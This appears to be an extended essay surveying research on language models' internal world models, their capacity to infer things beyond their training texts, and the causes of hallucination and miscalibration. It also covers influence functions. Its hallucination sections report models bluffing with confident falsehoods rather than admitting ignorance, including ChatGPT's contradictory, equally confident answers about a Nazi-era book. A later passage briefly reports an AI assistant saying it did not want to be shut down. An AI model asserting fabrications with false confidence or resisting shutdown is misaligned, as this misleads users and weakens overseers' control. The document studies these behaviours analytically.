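They then trained probes to read the board from the model's internal activity. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained model. When they altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. These first probes had to be fairly complex, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that simpler probes work if they are trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black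 from white. No game list states where the discs are, but working this out helps the model predict legal moves.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. On places the probe had not seen, the largest model scored an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

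A probe could do well even if the model stored only the country of each place, because the probe itself could learn where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training. The probe's error more than doubled but stayed well below chance. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot.

Much simpler methods recover part of the same map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which words each word appears near. These scored 0.50 to 0.59 on the places, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles did better than the word vectors, matching a smaller language model on places and the smallest Llama-2 on years of death. The language models were mostly better at choosing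 the right country or century, and no method was good at ordering items within a country or century. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why such simple methods work. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are.

Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe does not show that a model has a map beyond these word associations. This is a fair criticism of the probes, but his result also shows that ordinary sentences that never mention a coordinate can together indicate roughly where cities are. It is harder to say how much of its map Llama-2 inferred, since some web pages do state coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark thought that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities, but *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found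 that the city maps inside recent open models are still fragmented.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) avoided this uncertainty in *Connecting the Dots* by writing the training texts themselves. They invented labels such as "City 50337" for five real cities and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sentences stating the distance or direction from each labelled city to known ones. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained random errors. One distance places a city on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third decides between them, so no single sentence was enough to identify a city such as Paris.

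When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also pick a typical food of the hidden city's country from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries. In another experiment, models were trained only on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers used the probabilities that the trained models gave to each bias to correctly sort 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

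Models trained on the inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the function, but they struggled with more complicated ones. The hidden-city experiment used about 5,000 sentences per city, and the answer was a famous place that the model already had stored. A real corpus rarely contains so many clues about an obscure person or village. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are evidence that such inference is possible, but weaker evidence of how far it now extends.

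### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A model can make legal moves without representing the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

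Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests, which check whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes if and only if both routes lead to the same position. They used these tests on models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' predicted turns were almost always legal, and the models usually found the shortest route. But the street map implied by their routes contained impossible streets and flyovers, and their navigation broke down when the researchers forced detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

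In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside one of these models and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. They also activated the model's marker for one intersection and gave the model a turn to make. The activation of the marker for the correct next intersection rose the most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five largest increases in 93.3%.

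The failures happened because the model lost track of its position. Rides started about 9 moves from their destination in training, but typically 32 moves away in the test that produced the strange map. Late in a long ride, the signal for the current intersection weakened and markers for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers strengthened the signal or removed the interference, illegal turns became much less likely. A model can therefore infer a good map from directions alone and still use it unreliably, in which case the tracking needs fixing rather than the map.

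Changing the training may help. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that training a model to predict several steps ahead made its internal states more coherent but also encouraged illegal shortcuts. They reduced these shortcuts by tying the model's long-range predictions to the internal states it later reached.

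Physics provides a harder test, because the model must find a general law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each orbit written as a series of positions. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

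Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the earlier team had represented positions. That team split each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so the model began training with no indication that neighbouring intervals were close together. In a simpler simulation, Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the training data, which taught the model to recover from its own mistakes.

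They then varied how many past positions the model could see. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the gravitational force. A model that sees a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Probes showed that this is roughly what happened:

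| Positions the model could see | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with the longer context also made better predictions. Training on next-token prediction favors fitting an ellipse over calculating forces when the data contain errors, because the ellipse predicts better. The model used Newton's approach only when the researchers restricted it in a way that suits Newton's law, and they knew which quantities to probe for. Their result shows that this kind of model can represent the law, but gives little reason to expect it to discover an unknown one from prediction alone.

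Training a model to predict the next token preserves distinctions that affect that token but can blur others, even if a later question depends on them. Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on Othello tend to treat different boards alike if the boards allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern with taxi routes, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar internal markers.

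### Testing a model from 1930

A modern model's answer may already be somewhere in its enormous corpus, so it is usually hard to show that the model worked it out. Talkie, the model trained on English texts from before 1931, allows a cleaner test because its texts predate the first working programmable digital computers. Levine and colleagues gave it and other historical models a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

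The historical models did far worse than modern models with the same design, though the larger historical models did somewhat better than the smaller ones. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It changed one character, turning an addition into a subtraction. Books from before 1931 discuss ciphers and algebra, so the model may have learned from them about reversing an operation and applied the idea to a programming language that did not yet exist. The single edit could also be a lucky guess, particularly with 100 attempts.

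The team also measured talkie's surprise at short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, in bits per byte of text. Surprise is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. It increased after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This gradual rise could occur if talkie could partly predict the events of the 1930s, but also if the descriptions' vocabulary slowly became less familiar and some later texts had leaked into the corpus. A better test would compare each true description with a false one in similar words, such as the same election with a different winner.

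Levine and colleagues also propose asking whether historical models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Python results are very far from such a discovery.

### Learning from checked answers

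Training can go beyond imitating texts. Suppose a model solves a mathematical problem in 2% of its attempts, or about four times in 200. A program compares each final answer with the known one or, for a programming problem, runs the model's code on tests. The training procedure then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The new information is whether each attempt succeeded, so nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy.

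Chess shows how this differs from pooling. The models of Zhang and colleagues could remove the blunders of the players they imitated, but the best stayed near a rating of 1500. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with the rules of chess determining the winner, and became far stronger than the champion programs of its time. A language model usually starts from human text, but training on checked answers can similarly take it beyond what the writers of that text could do. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, suggests that training through interaction can strengthen what a model has learned about the world from predicting text.

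The method has limits. A model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from, and a checker that tests only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. Many questions have no automatic checker.

Mathematics and theoretical computer science suit the method well, and in 2026 they produced the clearest examples of models going beyond their texts. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow essentially as n², but the new algorithm lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

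For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement is worth only about 1%, even ignoring the method's other overhead. Its importance is theoretical, because other results depended on the assumption that no such method existed. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. The existing literature treated both assumptions as standard, so pooling it would have favoured the wrong answer. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model's output can contain things its training texts do not state.

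In the same month, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs.

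Little is publicly known about how either company trained these models. Checked answers and the human proofs in the training texts probably both contributed a good deal, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Puzzles in the archive

A model with tools can also obtain new evidence after training, for example by running programs or searching databases. Historians have begun to report discoveries made this way.

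Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, describes a German army message of 10 July 1941, encrypted with the Enigma machine, that nobody had deciphered until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did. The breakthrough apparently came from a July 2026 note on a website for historians of cryptography, reporting that researchers had found related radio messages, some of them unencrypted, in the German federal archives. Frode Weierud, a historian of cryptography, confirmed that the model's archive references were correct but could not tell where it had obtained the files. The solution can still be checked without trusting the model, because only the right Enigma key turns the message into readable German.

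Breen also used GPT-6 Astra to identify a French alchemical text from which Isaac Newton had freely translated a passage into Latin. Nobody seems to have made the connection before. Both texts had survived, so the model's contribution was the link between them, which anyone who reads French and Latin can check.

Breen's third example is less certain. The Elizabethan scholar John Dee left a book in a supposed angelic language that his assistant, Edward Kelley, claimed to receive in visions. GPT-6 Astra concluded that the book is almost entirely nonsense rather than code. It compared the repetitions in the text with Dee's diary and inferred that Kelley began repeating himself more after a particular date. Breen finds this plausible, since Kelley was probably a charlatan. But failing to find a code does not prove that none exists, and there is no decrypted message to confirm the result.

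Breen thinks models do best on problems that experts have already identified, that rely on digitized material and, most importantly, that have solutions people can clearly prove or disprove. He sees this last condition as a key reason models have advanced much faster in mathematics than in the humanities. His examples therefore come from the small part of history that resembles puzzle-solving, which limits what they show about the field as a whole.

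### Proofs and lost events

A proof contains what a reader needs to check it, because each step must follow from earlier steps or from accepted axioms. Its validity does not depend on whether a mathematician, a model or a random process wrote it. To check a claim about the past, such as "Shakespeare was born on 22 April 1564", a reader needs evidence from outside the sentence.

Reasoning about that evidence can go only so far. Let A and B be two possible versions of an event. By Bayes' theorem,

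odds of A over B, given the texts = odds before reading them × P(texts | A) / P(texts | B),

where P(texts | A) is the probability that these texts would exist if A had happened. If the texts were equally likely either way, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they started. The register's entry for Shakespeare's baptism on 26 April is about as likely after a birth on the 22nd as after one on the 23rd. A more intelligent reader would do the calculation faster but get the same result.

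*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language in general. Many different states of the world can produce the same text, so even a larger corpus may not be enough to tell them apart. Extra assumptions can narrow the possibilities, as when biographers supposed that families waited three days before a baptism, but the answer is then only as reliable as the assumption.

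New evidence can change the fraction. A genuine letter dated 22 April congratulating Shakespeare's parents on their new son would rule out the 23rd as his birthday. A model that reads newly scanned archives might be the first to notice such a letter. The Enigma message could be recovered because its encrypted text had survived, and unread papyri may likewise yield facts that nobody alive knows.

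## Why models assert falsehoods, and how far their confidence can be trusted

When the surviving texts don't settle a question, a historian can say so, but a language model often answers anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

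A base model with no information about Adam Kalai might spread its probability over every day of the year after the words "Adam Kalai was born on". The software then picks one date and prints it. The text doesn't include the date's probability, so the sentence looks the same whether that was 99% or 0.3%. The wording doesn't indicate doubt either, because it follows the training texts, and people who write biographies and obituaries usually know the dates they give. Post-training can teach a model to add "probably" or "I'm not sure", but the model produces these words in the same way as the date, so they are informative only if training has tied them to how often the model is right.

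### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that predicts text well must produce some kinds of falsehood at a minimum rate, even if every statement in its training corpus is true. Their result covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from rules or other facts. It does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

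The minimum rate depends on how many facts the corpus lacks. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the corpus itself, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Take a corpus with n statements of fact and set one aside at random. Its fact is missing from the rest of the corpus only if it appeared exactly once. The share of such statements therefore estimates how often the next statement from the same source would be new:

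probability that the next fact is new ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once. More formally, if a fact has probability p of appearing in any one statement, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all facts. The expected probability of a new fact is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost the same when n is large. Kestemont and colleagues used a related formula to estimate how many medieval works are lost.

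Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays:

| People | Mentions of each birthday | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

Here f₁/n is 200/1,000, so the next birthday statement has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday is not in the corpus. A base model that reproduces the statistics of its source will also state new birthdays about 20% of the time. It has no information about these dates, and a random date is wrong in 364 cases out of 365. The share of its birthday statements that are false is therefore about

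0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%.

The model may have memorized the birthdays of the 200 people mentioned once, so these errors need not be about them. Their number matters because it indicates how many other people are missing from the corpus. The predicted error rate is a share of statements, not of people, so it is 20% even though 65% of the people in this corpus appear only once.

The general proof has the same structure. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, on average, the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability in the source of the corpus.

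1. By the Good–Turing estimate, true statements missing from the corpus have a total probability of about f₁/n in the source.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements at least roughly the same total. Calibration only guarantees that the totals match within each group of equally probable statements, and a group can mix seen and unseen ones. But seen statements are so few that this makes little difference.
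3. Nothing in the corpus indicates which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Almost all of this probability therefore falls on falsehoods.

The result is

hallucination rate ≥ f₁/n − miscalibration − correction terms.

The corrections can be large. To hold with 99% certainty, the simplest version of the bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays this is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound guarantees nothing. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a sharper version that subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln n)/√n, where n is the number of statements in the corpus. This still guarantees nothing for 1,000 statements. For 100 million statements, 20% of which appear only once, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18%, minus any miscalibration.

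A much higher minimum hallucination rate would not hold in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that usually repeats facts from the corpus but, with probability f₁/n, makes up an unseen statement. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most f₁/n. In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

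### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that all these facts are true. Errors in the corpus would probably raise the hallucination rate, but other departures from the assumptions could lower it. For example, if some people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala concede that having several facts in one document might also lower the rate.

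The framework also defines truth in an unusual way. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that it counts a statement as a fact if the source of the corpus can produce it. "Shakespeare was born on 23 April 1564" would count as a fact. The bound measures how often a model departs from the record and does not include errors in the record itself.

The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. Almost every country's capital appears many times in a corpus, so f₁/n is close to zero and the bound predicts no errors. But an ordinary person's date of death may appear only in one obituary, and a Havana prisoner's sentence only in one line of a logbook. When a base model makes statements of these kinds about thinly recorded people, it can be expected to invent many of them. Removing duplicate pages from the corpus leaves more facts that appear only once, even though it removes no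 information.

Like the estimate of lost medieval works, f₁/n leaves out whatever was never written down, including people nobody wrote about. If a corpus mentions each of a hundred landowners many times and never mentions their labourers, its f₁/n is zero. That low figure is no reason to trust a model's answer when a user asks when one of the labourers was born.

### What abstaining changes

Hallucination is still not inevitable for a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The bound does not rule this out because the program is badly miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense: it says "I don't know" far more often than the training texts do.

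In the more common sense, a model is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure could meet this standard but fail the first. This explains why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated".

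Putting more admissions of ignorance into the training corpus does not solve the problem. The 2025 version of the theorem allows for them, and a base model learns to abstain at about the rate found in its training texts. Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination either. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same main assumptions, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, however large its corpus. To avoid hallucinating about arbitrary facts, a model therefore has to repeat what it has seen or abstain. The result does not rule out new proofs or decipherments, because it assumes that the corpus contains no clue to which unseen statements are true.

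*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues' more pessimistic theorem that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination. By that definition, "I don't know" is usually a hallucination too, so the theorem does little to settle whether a model can avoid confident falsehoods.

### Why tests reward guessing

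Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers compare models on tests that rarely reward abstaining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so even guessing someone's birthday at random, with p = 1/365, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

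Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but it would rank below o4-mini on accuracy, which is slightly higher for o4-mini.

The proposed remedy is to deduct L points for each error and to state this in the question. The expected score of a guess is then p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

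p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure; with a penalty of 3, more than 75%; and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

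| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed a third to more than two-thirds of the errors, but it also removed some correct answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score. (With no penalty for errors, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

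This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage one useful method, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason models bluff, because the experiment did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Other pressures also encourage bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings inherit this preference. New scoring rules for public tests would not change that. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users also rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model has to estimate the stakes.

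Even with the right incentives, a model has to recognize which of its answers are doubtful. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had never answered.

### What has changed since

Laboratories have adopted some of these ideas. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts a point for each error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors.

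Results from 2026 are still very uneven. The website Live in the Future gives figures from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest, or about 37% of all questions, and withheld a full answer on only about 6%. When Claude Opus 4.7 lacked the right answer, it usually abstained. GPT-5.5 came from the company whose researchers had described the problem, so knowing about the incentive was evidently not enough to remove it. All three models have since had successors.

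### Confidence inside the model

Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, because its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. This fits OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, in which the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning they matched much less well, although the finished model hallucinated less. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala blames this loss of calibration on post-training that scores "I don't know" as harshly as an error. The GPT-4 measurements cannot confirm this, because they show only the overall effect of post-training. They also come from an old model choosing between four letters, a much simpler task than judging a free answer.

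There are still some signs of whether a model's answer is reliable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models could judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Other researchers have found signs of likely errors in models' internal activity. Repeating a question is a cruder method that needs no access to the model's internals. If a model picks birthdays at random, as DeepSeek's three different dates suggest, two attempts will match only once in 365 times.

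These signals can help distinguish recall from guessing, but they don't show whether an answer is true. A model that has read on thousands of pages that Shakespeare was born on 23 April will give that date every time, and its internal activity may look like recall because the model is recalling what it read. Guesses can also agree by chance or because one wrong answer is especially plausible. In the SimpleQA experiment, between 9% and 20% of all answers were wrong even after the models had checked them for consistency.

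### How confidence responds to evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o changes sensibly when the models receive evidence. They gave the models questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, together with various passages, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Under Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claim, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged.

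GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions were as follows. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Passage supplied | Stated confidence | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% | 19.5 |
| Good evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% | 7.3 |
| Good evidence plus contradictory sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | 7.2 |
| Right answer reached by luck or a vague memory | 90.2% | 88% | 4.0 |
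| Conflicting evidence | 87.5% | 67.5% | 20.0 |
| Evidence for a different question | 86.1% | 70% | 17.1 |

Good evidence worked as it should. Conflicting evidence lowered GPT-4o's confidence by only five points, leaving it 20 points above the model's accuracy. An irrelevant passage lowered confidence slightly more than a conflicting one did. GPT-3.5 did much worse on arithmetic, where conflicting evidence raised its average confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

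The comparison with Bayesian rules is loose because the rules concern confidence in one fixed claim, while the test recorded confidence in whatever answer the model gave, which could change with the passage. GPT-3.5 may have adopted the false reasoning it was shown and become confident in a new wrong answer. Lower confidence after an irrelevant passage is also not clearly irrational if the model treats the passage as relevant. Passages from a different field, such as a sum supplied with a trivia question, affected the models less.

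Both models stated more confidence when a passage cited a reputable authority than when it cited an anonymous post, but their accuracy was sometimes higher with the anonymous post. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) ran a related test on fifteen models in *Belief in the Machine*. The models confirmed true statements 92.1% of the time when the user began with "I know that", and 85.7% of the time without such a cue. These are all old models, and neither study is a guide to current error rates. Kim and colleagues also did not compare the models with people. Most usefully, they found that stated confidence can stay near 90% while accuracy varies by more than 20 points.

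### One book, several answers

Waddington met the same problem when she asked ChatGPT exactly when *Der Giftpilz* appeared. This antisemitic children's book came out in 1938, the year of the annexation of Austria and the November pogrom, and when it appeared relative to such events affects how historians read it. ChatGPT said that Julius Streicher had written the book, but Streicher published it and Ernst Hiemer wrote it. After she corrected this, ChatGPT pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, where she found the entry.

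In a later session, ChatGPT said that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it linked to a supposedly scholarly resource that turned out to be a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to Streicher as a martyr. Waddington reports that all of these answers came with "identical confidence".

She does not say which versions she used or whether they searched the web, so the causes are uncertain. The wrong author probably came from association, since many texts must mention Streicher together with the book. The diary entry could have come from the weights or from a retrieved page. The later denial is the least justified of the answers, whatever its cause, because one entry is enough to show that Goebbels mentioned the book, while showing that he never did would require searching the whole diary. A model's failure to recall an entry is very weak evidence that none exists, particularly since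 it may recall a fact in one session and miss it in the next.

Asking the model again would have shown that its answers about Goebbels contradicted each other, but not which one was right. A system that abstained whenever its answers disagreed would have withheld the genuine lead along with the false denial. Waddington knew which answer was right because she had read the entry.

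## Tracing an assertion back to the texts behind it

A reader who, unlike Waddington, has only the model's answer must first find the text behind it, and that phrase can mean three things:

- the training texts that caused the model to give the answer;
- the texts that support the answer, because they state it or contain evidence for it;
- the texts that the model cites.

In a careful work of history, the source of a claim, the evidence for it and the text cited for it are often the same document. For example, a historian takes a date from a parish register and cites the register in a footnote. With a language model, these can be three different documents, and the cited one may not exist.

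*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that correctly completed the sentence "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". Of 365 million training passages, the one with the highest estimated influence on this answer was a profile of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model guesses from associations between names and nationalities. A text that supports the answer would have to say that Shumye died there. If asked for a source, a model might name neither text and instead cite an encyclopedia, because that is what people usually cite for such facts.

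The answer is true, and a reader can confirm it by finding a report of the death. But if the answer was a guess based on the first name, it would probably have been Addis Ababa wherever Shumye had died. To detect such a guess, a reader has to find out what caused the answer.

### How influence functions work

The direct way to find out whether a text caused an answer is to delete the text, retrain the model and compare the answers. For a large model, that costs millions of dollars per text. Influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights.

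Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training texts, and let θ* be the weights that make it as low as possible. Now give one text, m, a small extra weight ε. The best weights are then those that minimize

J(θ) + ε L(m, θ),

where L(m, θ) is the loss on text m. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(m, θ) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the best weights move:

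dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ*).

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply J curves in each direction. The last step is to choose the output to explain. Let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an answer after a certain prompt. Then

influence of m on the answer = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ*).

Multiplying the influence of text m by 1/N gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of the text, and multiplying it by −1/N gives the estimated effect of removing one. The influence is high if the parameter changes that make text m more probable also make the answer more probable, after allowing for how much those changes would worsen the model's predictions of the rest of the corpus.

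A model with a single weight, θ, can serve as a check on the formula. Suppose its loss on a text is ½(θ − x)², where x is a number in the text. H is then 1, and the average loss over 100 texts is lowest when θ is the average of their numbers, say 10. For a new text with x = 20, the formula predicts that θ will rise by (20 − 10)/100 = 0.1, to 10.1. This is very close to the true new average, 1,020/101 ≈ 10.099.

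For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore made several approximations:

1. Real training stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and H may then have no usable inverse. They replaced it with G + λI, where G is a related matrix that never curves downwards and λI is a small addition that makes it invertible.
2. They treated the model's layers as independent and built each layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means working with two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 instead of one of a million by a million.
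3. They used only the weights in one type of layer, which contains the majority of them.
4. They searched only part of the corpus, since computing a gradient for every training text would cost about as much as training the model. For some questions they considered only the 10,000 texts that best matched the question's distinctive words. For others they scanned at least 10 million text sequences, sharing the work among many questions.

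Replacing H also changes what the method estimates. It now predicts how the finished model would shift if it fitted text m slightly better while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were. It no longer predicts the result of retraining from scratch. The team's estimates agreed with this narrower target about as well as those of a much slower standard method, but the team did not test how well the target matches what happens in training.

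The results suggest that most answers come from the combined effect of many texts rather than a single source. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the text would raise the probability of the whole answer by only about 10%.

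The kind of text that most influenced an answer also changed with the size of the model. The team traced an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the statement, and one was about the election of a bishop in Connecticut. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer seems lonely and asks its crew why they have to leave. A larger model's answer can therefore depend on texts that a search for shared words would miss.

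### Testing the estimates by retraining

Other researchers doubt that influence functions find the right texts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that these functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. One fundamental reason they give is that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

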